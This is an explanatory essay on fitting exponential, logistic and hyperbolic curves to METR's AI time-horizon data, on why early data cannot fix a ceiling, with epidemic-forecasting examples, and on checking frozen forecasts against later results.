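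The best evidence for the exponential comes from METR's check of whether the trend in recent systems also held for older ones. METR first measured only systems released from 2023 onwards, on tasks of a minute or more, and found a doubling time of about six months. Older systems fail nearly all such tasks, so METR wrote 66 very short ones to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The long-run trend agreed with the recent one within the margin of error. This is closer to an out-of-sample test than any R² is. However, OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested substitutes and plotted them at the original release dates.

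METR also checked whether progress had plateaued on messier tasks. It scored its longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. Systems did worse on the messier tasks, but between January 2023 and May 2025 the success rate on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half.

The choice of success rate hardly affects the slope, because the 80% horizon doubles every 204 days, about as fast as the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses the gap between the two horizons to estimate that about 14 months after a system can do a task half the time, a later system will do it 80% of the time. This estimate relies on doubling times of 212 and 213 days, from the first version of the paper that reported these horizons.

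The choice of start year matters much more. The last column of this table starts from o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025 and applies each doubling time until it reaches 167 hours, a month of human work.

| Systems | Tasks | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | All | 207 days | December 2028 |
| 2023–2025 | Without the very short ones | 172 days | May 2028 |
| 2024 only | All | 143 days | November 2027 |
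| 2024 only, early analysis | Without the very short ones | About 3 months | November 2026 |

METR's central estimate from the full trend is mid-2029, a little later than the date in the first row, because o3 lies above the trend line. Chance would rarely put o3 that far above the line (p = 0.006), which suggests that growth had sped up by the time o3 was released. But METR had only seven frontier systems from 2024 and 2025, and it has little confidence in a trend fitted to those alone.

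Errors in the human task times can also change the fitted growth rate. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with estimated repair times, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days. METR then timed people on four of the bugs that annotators had estimated would take under 15 minutes, and the repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the estimates are too short mainly for easy tasks, they shorten the measured horizons of weaker systems most, which makes growth look faster than it was.

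METR's fitting rule leaves out systems at the recent end of the series that exceed its 16-hour reliability limit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows the same rule and fits one line starting in 2019 and another starting in 2023. Near the cut-off, the rule drops systems that lie above the trend and keeps those that lie below it, which lowers the fitted slope.

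### A logistic curve that bends in June 2025

Ge and his two co-authors, all at the University of Pennsylvania, took 15 frontier systems from METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve with three parameters:

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

Here γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets the steepness and δ₂ sets the timing. The fit minimises the squared error in h rather than in its logarithm. The fitted curve's inflection point falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

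They present this as a rebuttal of METR, which they say claims that a fitted logistic curve bends only far in the future. In its current version, METR instead says that, with no sign of levelling off in the data, it is "essentially impossible to predict" whether or when a plateau will come.

Only three of the 15 systems, Grok-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, came out after the supposed inflection point. The date also implies a ceiling of between three and four hours, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point and the best horizons in spring 2025 were a little under two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling, with a horizon of almost 12 hours.

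In addition to this curve, Ge and colleagues propose a mechanism for a slowdown. They think that the gains from larger models and more training data were running out by 2024, and that progress then came mainly from training models to reason step by step before they answer, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. New techniques tend to improve fastest just after their introduction. On this view, METR's straight line joins two separate S-curves, and extending it assumes that a third will begin before the second levels off.

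Their two-part model multiplies the components:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)),

where b is base ability, r is reasoning ability and both are logistic curves in the release date. For systems without reasoning, r is zero. This time they fitted the model to the individual passes and failures behind METR's horizons. The base curve bends on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. So the same researchers, with the same data, have total capability slowing from mid-2025 under one model and from around mid-2026 under the other.

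They support the multiplication with a theorem about k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2.

They prove that f grows like exp(kx) before time zero, keeps growing until the last curve bends at x = kα, and from then on stays between a quarter and 1. This is because the proportional growth rate of σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), which is close to 1 well before its bend and close to 0 well after it. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the growth rate of the product is roughly the number of curves that have not bent yet.

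With three curves spaced 4 apart, the rate is about 3 at the start, 2 between the first and second bends, 1 between the second and third, and almost 0 after the third. Ge and colleagues describe the middle stretch as exponential growth with a shrinking base. The doubling time lengthens with every bend, so the trend would curve steadily downwards on METR's logarithmic chart. METR's actual data points have, if anything, curved upwards since 2024.

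The fitted model can match that upward turn because, unlike the theorem, it represents reasoning as 1 + γ₂r, a factor that stays near 1 until reasoning arrives and so adds no growth before then. A series of such factors, arriving at even intervals and each multiplying capability by the same amount, would average out to a steady exponential as long as new ones kept coming. This version suits the argument better than the theorem does, but it makes the forecast depend on whether there will be another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, which Ge and colleagues leave to people who know the field.

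They later turned the paper into a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 and changed the title from a question to a statement, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract keeps the earlier claims, including that the inflection point has already passed, and adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. The new title goes further than the February version, in which they called continued exponential growth plausible and said that data alone could not rule out either shape.

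### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Ge and colleagues compare five fits by their mean squared error in the horizon. The last column gives the square root of that error, which is a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Trend parameters | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 3 | Squared error in minutes | 27 | 5 min |
| Two-part, logistic | 6 | Likelihood of passes and failures | 204 | 14 min |
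| METR's exponential | 2 | Squared error in logarithms | 340 | 18 min |
| Two-part, flexible spline | 14 | Likelihood of passes and failures | 512 | 23 min |
| Two-part, exponential | 6 | Likelihood of passes and failures | 2,875 | 54 min |

The logistic curve has less than a tenth of the exponential's squared error in minutes, but that measure depends almost entirely on how well a curve fits the newest systems. If a curve predicts twice the true horizon for both GPT-2 and GPT-5, it misses GPT-2 by 2 seconds and GPT-5 by 137 minutes, so the squared error for GPT-5 is about 17 million times as large. The two errors would count equally if they were measured in logarithms.

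Only the single logistic was fitted by minimizing the same error measure used to rank the curves in the table. METR's line was not intended to minimize error in minutes.

Two of the results show how much this matters. The two-part exponential becomes an ordinary exponential when γ₂ is zero, so it can always match METR's curve, yet its error is more than eight times as large. The two-part logistic also contains the single logistic as a special case, yet its error is more than seven times that of the single logistic. A more flexible curve can only do worse than its own special case if the two were fitted to different targets. The table therefore compares fitting methods at least as much as curve shapes. Ge and colleagues say the comparison "is not fair", partly for this reason and partly because every figure in it is an in-sample fit.

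Errors in METR's time-horizon measurements tend to be proportional to the horizon rather than a fixed number of minutes. Least squares works best when all the points are about equally noisy, which favours fitting the logarithm of the horizon. But a logarithmic fit gives a two-second horizon from 2019 as much weight as the latest system's, and someone who only wants to forecast next year might reasonably object. Starting the series in 2023 addresses that objection without letting three or four points determine the fit.

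### Waves of AI systems, added together

A single logistic curve allows for one rise and one plateau. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, start from the history of AI, which has had three booms with slumps in between, and add one logistic curve for each boom:

N(t) = a₀ + the sum, over the waves, of aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)).

Each wave has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a width wᵢ, and the three-wave model has ten parameters in total. Jin and colleagues fitted them by least squares to data from 1950 to 2023. They found midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024, with ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665. They conclude that AI is now developing at its fastest and that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They therefore see no technological singularity in sight.

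The numbers 15, 63 and 1,665 are counts of well-known AI systems. The series is a running total that counts every system equally, whatever it can do, so one that writes software for hours adds as much as a chess program. A midpoint in 2024 means the number of new notable systems per year peaks about then. Capability could still grow faster afterwards if developers released fewer but much stronger systems. A second series, the running total of AI papers on a preprint server, gives a midpoint in late 2024 and a similar fading by about 2036, but it measures research activity, not capability.

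The dates also depend on the convention Jin and colleagues use to mark the end of a wave, which is two standard deviations past its midpoint. A standard deviation is πw/√3, or 7.9 years for the third wave. By then, the curve has reached 97% of its ceiling. That ceiling is more than twice the fitted curve's total for 2023. The midpoint falls just after the last data point, so no observation comes from the half of the wave in which growth slows.

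The three waves fit the data better than simple alternatives, with an R² of 0.9996, compared with 0.985 for one logistic and 0.945 for an exponential. Jin and colleagues also report the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter, with lower scores better. The exponential scores 444, the single logistic 371 and the three waves 168.6. A curve called the log-periodic power law effectively ties with the three waves at 168.9.

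The runner-up, the log-periodic power law, complicates the paper's conclusion. Physicists devised it for financial bubbles, and in its usual form it builds up to a breaking point at a finite date. A model with a plateau and a model with something like a singularity therefore fit the total count of AI systems equally well. The three-wave model clearly fits best on one of the other series, systems from universities.

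### Hyperbolas and the date of infinity

Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a LessWrong post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, proposed the curve

h = A / (T − t)^q,

in which the horizon becomes infinite at date T. This is the hyperbola x′ = kx^(1+ε) with q = 1/ε. The author expected such a pattern from an analogy with physics, where some quantities diverge in this way as a material approaches a change of state. With q = 1, the error was a third of the exponential's, and larger values of q did better still.

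The blow-up date depended heavily on q, which the author chose by hand.

| q | Blow-up date | Time from a one-month horizon to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | About 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | About 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | Under 4 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | Over 7 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | About 12 months |

The author capped q at 3, reasoning that a system that can do month-long tasks should be close to being able to do anything, so the last column should be short.

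A reader called gjm then found that the code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. It then compared the two by their error in the horizons, which put the exponential at a disadvantage. When gjm fitted the exponential to the horizons too, its total error was 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author agreed that the comparison was wrong and added a correction at the top of the post. METR had also tried a hyperbola on its own data and found it fitted poorly.

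As q grows and T moves further away to match, the hyperbola approaches an ordinary exponential, since (1 − kt/q)^(−q) approaches exp(kt). The original fit kept improving as q rose to its cap of 3, which already suggested an exponential trend.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes a stronger case for a finite date by measuring AI systems against human reliability. People fail long tasks too, and METR recorded how often its paid professionals did. The paper therefore defines the horizon as the longest task on which the system is still more reliable than those professionals. For GPT-5 this is 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. The human-relative horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's over the same period.

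There is a mathematical reason to expect this measure to blow up. Write the log-odds of success on a task of length t as a − b·ln t, once for the AI system and once for people. The 50% horizon is where ln t = a/b, and it becomes infinite only if b falls to zero, meaning that longer tasks are no harder at all. The human-relative horizon is where the two lines cross:

ln t = (a_AI − a_human) / (b_AI − b_human).

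AI systems already have the higher a, so the crossing point becomes infinite once their success rate falls no faster with task length than people's does. If the numerator stays at 2 and t is in minutes, the crossing point is two and a half hours when the slopes differ by 0.4, 15 days when they differ by 0.2, and over 900 years when they differ by 0.1.

The data on this measure also favour a hyperbola. Weights calculated from AIC scores, which divide the support between rival curves, are 0.99 for the hyperbola and 0.01 for the exponential. For METR's own 50% horizon, the weights are 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola, so the data support both almost equally. If the hyperbola is extended, AI systems become more reliable than METR's professionals at every task length on 2 September 2026. If people did better on long tasks than METR recorded, succeeding on 80% of 16-hour tasks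 instead of 22%, the date would move to April 2027.

These dates rest on weak human data. METR says it gave its professionals poor incentives to finish long tasks, and extending their results implies that they would complete only about 3% of month-long ones. It would not mean much for AI systems to beat a success rate that low at every length beyond a month. The hyperbola's large weight also comes from an analysis that left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and according to the post, the result changes with the choice of systems. Projecting the slope directly puts the catch-up around 2029, but that trend is noisy, with an R² of about 0.3.

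The new measure soon gave a strange result. Once METR had tested Claude Opus 4.5, the model's slope was almost the same as the human one, and a critical LessWrong thread was titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 840,000 years. The measure's proposer replied that individual horizons are very sensitive to the human data, but that a stronger human baseline moves the date of human-level reliability only from early to late 2026. A critic in the same thread expected horizons to keep growing exponentially until the last few doublings. The proposer also thinks that horizons on METR's own measure are probably growing exponentially, so the two hardly disagree about that measure.

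### Several shapes that fit equally well

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes a broader comparison, fitting eight curves to four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It fits each curve to the data up to a given date and scores its predictions for the next six months, rather than ranking the curves by in-sample fit. It then moves the date forward by one observation and repeats the process.

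On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models start from a higher level and improve two to three times as fast. A single line fit best on WeirdML, perhaps because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. On each of the other measures, several steadily accelerating curves fit almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI declines to name a growth rate.

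Epoch AI's results suggest that reasoning is a separate source of growth that arrived in 2024, as Ge and colleagues claim. The results provide little evidence for or against the plateau that Ge and colleagues also predict, because none of Epoch AI's eight candidate curves levels off towards a ceiling. All eight are straight lines, pairs of straight lines or curves that bend upwards.

The statistician Jonas Moss did include a curve with a ceiling. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), he used a Bayesian form of item response theory, which starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and narrows it using the data. He estimated the difficulty of each task, the ability of each system and the path of ability over time together, whereas METR adds the release dates afterwards. Linear growth in ability again corresponds to exponential growth in hours.

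He tried four paths, using data from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The dates are his average estimates for when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years. The 125-year figure comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of an automated coder.

| Path of ability | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 |
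| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss scored the four curves by how well they predict each result when it is left out, and the scores differ by about 6 points at most, too little to choose between them. But the linear and quadratic curves reach a time horizon of one month ten months apart, and a horizon of 125 years more than two and a half years apart. The linear curve gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's figure for the same data.

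Moss also tried a path with a singularity. His estimate of its date almost exactly matched his starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law allowed for growth either faster or slower than exponential, and the fitted curve was faster, so Moss found no sign of slower-than-exponential growth so far. The saturating path still fits because it can follow the same points and level off later.

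A METR researcher objected that the earlier systems, back to GPT-2, would probably rule out some of these shapes, leaving the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law. When Moss added those systems, the four scores moved to within about 3 points of each other, but none of the smooth curves fit a visible kink around 2024 well. He didn't test two straight lines joined at a corner, the shape closest to the one that fit best in Epoch AI's analysis. As he notes, his intervals are also too narrow because he treated the human task times as exact.

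Moss also claimed that METR overstates horizons at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and he argued that METR's figure describes a task of average difficulty, while a user faces a random one. On random tasks, he put the best system's 80% horizon at about 6 minutes. METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects this variation because they fit it to every attempt at every task, and Moss withdrew his description of their method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task times as real differences in difficulty. In Moss's model, using random tasks instead of average ones delays a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the path. Switching from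 the quadratic to the linear path delays it by 12 to 21 months.

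## Why early data do not fix a ceiling

The saturating curve that Moss tried fitted METR's data about as well as his three curves without a ceiling. Any logistic curve can do this if its ceiling is high enough. The logistic equation, x′ = kx(1 − x/L), differs from the exponential only in the damping term, x/L, which is almost zero while the level x is far below the ceiling L. Early data therefore contain very little information about L. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that the available data cannot narrow a parameter to a useful range.

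Suppose a time horizon starts at 1 hour and would double every four months if nothing slowed it. The table gives the horizon in hours with no ceiling and with two possible ceilings.

| Months | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 8 | 3.88 | 3.99 | 4 |
| 12 | 7.48 | 7.94 | 8 |
| 24 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 40 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

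After a year, the highest and lowest figures are 7% apart, while METR's measurements can be off by a factor of two. The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a small change in that rate can account for most of the remaining gap. An exponential that doubles every 4.1 months instead of every 4 stays within 2% of the 100-hour curve throughout the first year.

### The ceiling trades off against the inflection point

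Write m for the time of the inflection point. The logistic solution then becomes

x(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))).

Long before m, the exponential in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it makes no difference, which leaves

x(t) ≈ L exp(−km) · exp(kt).

Early data can determine the growth rate k and the product L exp(−km), but not the ceiling L and the inflection point m separately. If the ceiling doubles and the inflection point comes one doubling time later, the product stays the same, and so does the early curve. A ceiling a thousand times higher fits the same early data if the inflection point comes about ten doubling times later.

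Collecting more early data barely helps to estimate the ceiling. A reader commenting on the blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* described simulating 10,000 noisy readings from the early part of a logistic curve with a growth rate of 1. The 90% interval for the growth rate was 0.91 to 1.01, but the ceiling and the inflection point remained poorly determined.

### How many readings it takes

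The trade-off weakens as the series nears its inflection point. The logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)) has a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at x = 0. The LessWrong post *estimating logistic curves* gives about 0.51e^(0.69x) as the exponential hardest to distinguish from this curve before the inflection point.

| x | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
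| 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.03 |

The logistic and exponential curves are never more than 0.02 apart up to the inflection point, but by x = 2 the exponential is more than twice as high as the logistic.

The two curves are less alike in proportional terms, because at x = −4 the exponential is 80% higher than the logistic. For data with proportional errors, such as time horizons, a different exponential is harder to rule out. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the logistic curve at x = −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 comes within 14% of all five values. Those values span almost five doublings and reach the inflection point, yet measurement error of a factor of two would hide the bend.

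The post also calculates how many readings an analyst would need to tell a logistic curve from its closest exponential. The analyst first considers both curves equally likely and wants the expected probability of the wrong curve to be below 1 in 16. Noise is a percentage of the logistic curve's level at its inflection point.

| Last reading, as a share of the ceiling | Readings needed with 1% noise | Readings needed with 10% noise |
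|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 6 | 69 |
| A third | 3 | 38 |
| Half | 1 | 14 |
| Two-thirds | 1 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 1 | 5 |

These are minimums because they assume that every reading comes from the point where the curves differ most, that the errors are independent, and that the analyst has only one exponential to rule out. A real forecaster has to consider all possible exponentials. Far below the ceiling, waiting for the series to rise helps most because the gap between the curves grows exponentially. Reducing the noise helps less, and taking more readings at the same level helps least.

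Estimating the ceiling is harder than showing that one exists. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a blogger generated 16 readings at random times from a curve with a ceiling of 1, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and planned to repeat this 1,000 times. The fitting software returned no estimate when the readings stopped at 12% of the ceiling or at the inflection point. With readings up to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, so an estimate could still be 70% too high when the series had almost finished growing. Readings up to 95% narrowed the range to between 0.90 and 1.18.

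*Sigmoids behaving badly* concludes that forecasts from S-curves tend to be poor unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point, and the simulation results are consistent with this.

A logistic fit that places the inflection point too early also puts the ceiling too low. This probably explains why Ge and colleagues' fit to METR's time horizons implied a ceiling of three to four hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded.

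### Epidemics before the peak

Epidemiologists fit logistic curves to the total number of infections, and in early 2020 several groups used them to forecast Covid-19. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, showed why those forecasts were so fragile. If three equally spaced readings y₁, y₂ and y₃ lie on a logistic curve, its ceiling is exactly

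L = y₁ + (y₂ − y₁)² / (y₂Φ), where Φ = y₂/y₃ − y₁/y₂.

Estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve involves dividing by a quantity, Φ, that is zero in exponential growth, where each reading is the same multiple of the one before. Early in a logistic curve, Φ is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimate.

Their example has a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 10. Take readings at times 0, 2.5 and 5, when the curve is at 7.6% of its ceiling and Φ is 0.012. If the first two readings are perfect and only the last is wrong, the formula gives these ceilings:

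| Error in the last reading | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| −3% | 0.56 |
| −1% | 0.79 |
| None | 1.00 |
| +1% | 1.35 |
| +2% | 2.04 |
| +3% | 4.13 |
| +4% | None: no logistic curve passes through the points |

At that stage, according to Prasse and colleagues, a small error in the last reading causes an error more than 100 times as large in the estimated ceiling. Errors in the other two readings would increase it further. The growth rate is the parameter least sensitive to error, which is why short-term forecasts can be good when long-term ones are useless. The team found this pattern in simulations with noise of only 0.05% and 0.2% of the ceiling, and in Dutch Covid-19 data up to 29 March 2020.

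### Epidemics after the peak

Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*. They studied six growth models, including the logistic curve with extra parameters that change its shape. All six were structurally identifiable, meaning that perfect data would determine their parameters uniquely. For this to hold, one model, which tracks people through stages of infection, needed the population size as an input.

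Passing this test is little help to a forecaster with noisy data. Three perfect readings determine a logistic curve at any stage, but the last table shows the effect of a 4% error. Liyanage and colleagues therefore also tested practical identifiability, meaning whether noisy data determine the parameters. They fitted the models to mpox, Covid-19 and Ebola outbreaks, generated 1,000 artificial datasets at each of four noise levels from 1% to 20%, and tried to recover the original parameters. They concluded that all the models they tested this way were practically identifiable.

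Those outbreaks had already peaked and declined, so the test does not show what a forecaster could have estimated before the peak. The reported errors are also suspiciously small. With 20% noise, one model's average error in the final size of the mpox outbreak was 0.002%, but a few dozen weekly counts with that much noise would normally produce an error of a few per cent. The noise may have been 0.2 of a case instead of 20%.

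The fits to the real outbreaks are more useful evidence. Three of the models have a parameter for the final size, and their estimates were close, at 29,000 to 31,000 cases for mpox, 190,000 to 210,000 for Covid-19 and 11,000 to 13,000 for Ebola. Once the data include the bend, the choice of S-shaped curve matters much less.

The same fits show how far real outbreaks depart from the logistic curve's symmetry. In the Richards model, C′ = rC(1 − (C/K)^a), C is the total number of cases so far, K is the final size, and the inflection point comes when C reaches a fraction (1 + a)^(−1/a) of K. In the ordinary logistic, a = 1 and that fraction is half. With the fitted values of a, it is 43% for mpox and Ebola and 38% for Covid-19. Someone who recognised the inflection point immediately and doubled the case count, as the ordinary logistic implies, would have underestimated the final size by 14% to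 23%.

### Slowdowns that begin late

Most forecasters don't know the exact form of the damping, which makes their problem harder. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* compares five curves that start at the same level, 0.001, with the same growth rate. Each follows x′ = x(1 − H), where H is the fraction of the growth rate lost to damping, but H depends on the level x differently for each curve.

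| Damping, H | Growth lost at level 0.01 | Growth lost at level 0.1 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(x/2) | 7% | 22% | 2 |
| x (the logistic) | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| 3x − 1, or zero if that is negative | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| (2x)² | 0.04% | 4% | 0.5 |
| 0 (the exponential) | 0% | 0% | None |

Of the four curves that level off, the one that slows most at the start has the highest ceiling. An early slowdown is therefore not reliable evidence of a low ceiling unless the forecaster already knows the form of the damping.

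The third curve in the table is a worse problem because it grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling. Even perfect data from before that point could not show that a ceiling exists. Something similar can happen when a new product spreads. The early buyers are enthusiasts, and if the rest of the public decides in a different way, sales to enthusiasts don't indicate the size of the market.

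### What can supply the missing information

Forecasters can sometimes work out a ceiling from the process itself. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and a factory cannot use more electricity than its supply can deliver. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* also gives a tighter limit for a disease in a well-mixed population,

L = Ω(1 − 1/R₀),

where Ω is the population and R₀ is the number of people each infected person would infect if everyone else were still susceptible. With R₀ = 3, the limit is two-thirds of the population.

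This textbook limit of two-thirds is exact for the share of people infected at one time with a disease they can catch again, the case in which Prasse and colleagues derive a logistic curve. If the disease leaves people immune, current infections peak when two-thirds of people have been infected. The total share ever infected keeps rising after that and ends at 94% in the standard equations.

Even when the ceiling is known, the timing remains uncertain, because different forms of damping approach the same ceiling at different speeds. The essay suggests drawing the undamped exponential first and then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it. A logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling reaches half the ceiling about one doubling time after the exponential does, which is when the exponential reaches the full ceiling.

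Related series that have already slowed can also help forecasters estimate a ceiling. They can use earlier outbreaks of similar diseases to estimate the final size of a new one, and the Richards fits suggest multiplying the cases at the inflection point by 2.3 to 2.6 instead of 2. This works only if the series slow for the same reason. A benchmark score that levels off because the test has run out of hard questions doesn't help estimate the ceiling of a time horizon.

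It is also hard to tell whether a trend will stop at the limit of the current technology. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it neared its own limit and a better one replaced it. The last stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer could have calculated that limit, but not whether anyone would pay for the next generation and push the record higher. AI forecasters know what data centres cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, or why larger models trained on more data keep improving so predictably.

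If neither the mechanism nor a related series supplies a ceiling, the ceiling comes from the forecaster's assumptions. A Bayesian analysis at least states them openly as a prior, which sets how likely each value is before the data are considered. Suppose the ceiling of a time horizon could be anywhere from 2 to 200 hours. The median is 101 hours if every hour in that range is equally likely, but 20 hours if every doubling is. Neither choice is neutral, and early data will hardly change either figure, so forecasters should publish the prior and show how the answer changes under another one. If the ceiling changes with the prior, the data have not determined it. Moss's estimate of a singularity date, which almost matched his starting assumption, failed this kind of check.

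### Does every exponential become a sigmoid?

People often respond to AI forecasts by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. This is true of anything that uses up energy, materials or people, but less clearly true of a statistic such as the 50% time horizon, which would become infinite if a system's success rate stopped falling as tasks got longer. But the money, chips and electricity behind AI progress are limited, so growth that depends on them must slow at some point.

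Exponential growth must eventually slow, but that fact alone doesn't determine when. If a quantity doubles every four months and its limit is a billion times today's level, exponential growth can continue for about ten years. If the limit is only a million times today's level, it can continue for about six years and eight months. Forecasters have often been wrong to expect a trend to slow soon because it had to slow eventually.

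Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's Law as a default for someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend. Under this rule, a trend will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it changes within the next y years is y/(T + y). If the current era of AI is dated from 2019, T is seven years and the chance of a change within two years is 22%. But T is counted from the trend's last change of shape, and growth in METR's time horizons appears to have sped up in 2024. Starting there makes T two years and raises the chance to 50%. The next change could be another acceleration, so neither figure is the probability of a plateau.

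Growth that has a ceiling can also look exponential in early data. A logistic series far below its ceiling closely fits an exponential, and a series with late damping fits one perfectly until the damping begins. METR's straight line on a logarithmic chart is good evidence about the growth rate so far, but weak evidence that growth has no limit.

An unseen ceiling delays a forecast more when the threshold is closer to the ceiling. A logistic series that starts far below its ceiling L takes −ln(1 − M/L)/k longer to reach level M than an exponential with the same initial growth rate k. With an initial doubling time of four months, the delay is under three weeks if the threshold is a tenth of the ceiling, four months if it is half and 13 months if it is nine-tenths.

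## Capability forecasts checked against later results

Early data often fit a logistic curve and an exponential about equally well, but the two curves give very different levels a few years later, so later results settle many of these disputes. This works only if the forecast and the measure it is checked against stay the same. Forecasters tend to refit their curves as new systems appear, and METR changed its tasks and corrected its code while several forecasts about its data were still unresolved.

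### What a fair test requires

The forecaster first records the curve, its intervals and the date of the last measurement used to fit the curve, and leaves them unchanged. The forecaster then compares the forecast with later measurements, calculating the error both as a difference in hours and in doublings. The error in doublings is log₂(measured/forecast), which is 1 if the measured horizon is twice the forecast and −1 if it is half. Both errors are worth reporting, because an average error in hours depends mostly on the newest systems.

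Checking the curve also requires a second curve for comparison, usually a plain exponential, fixed on the same date. If a curve with a ceiling or a singularity doesn't predict new data better than the exponential, its extra parameters haven't helped. The tests and scoring must also stay the same, or the forecaster has to predict METR's revisions as well as AI progress. One measurement can be off by a factor of two, so a single miss of less than a doubling is weak evidence against the forecast.

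### METR's seven-month trend

In March 2025, METR reported that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months (an estimated 212 days) since 2019. The newest system in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. A simple way to turn this trend into a fixed forecast is to start from 59 minutes and assume the same doubling time.

METR then measured several leading systems on the original tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the results for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5. *47* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein, gives the result for Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares these results with the frozen forecast and with a faster forecast that uses a doubling time of 143 days, METR's rate for systems released in 2024 alone.

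| System, release in 2025 | Measured | 212-day forecast | Miss in doublings | 143-day forecast | Miss in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April | 92 min | 70 min | 0.4 | 76 min | 0.3 |
| Grok 4, July | 110 min | 92 min | 0.3 | 114 min | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, August | 137 min | 101 min | 0.4 | 131 min | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November | 289 min | 144 min | 1.0 | 222 min | 0.4 |

(METR's revised paper puts o3 at 110 minutes, which would make both forecasts for it look worse.)

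The seven-month forecast was too low for all four systems, by 18 to 36 minutes for the first three and by 145 minutes for the last. No single miss is larger than METR's measurement error, but all four are in the same direction. The 143-day rate did much better without using any data from 2025. METR should not be credited with that forecast, though, because it had little confidence in a trend based on so few systems. Choosing the best of several published rates after the results are known is another way of fitting the curve to those results.

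Growth within 2025 was less of a surprise than it appears from the table. Using data up to November 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days on the original tasks for systems released since 2023, close to its estimate of 172 days for systems released between 2023 and April 2025. The seven-month estimate was too long mainly because it included the years before 2023, when growth was slower.

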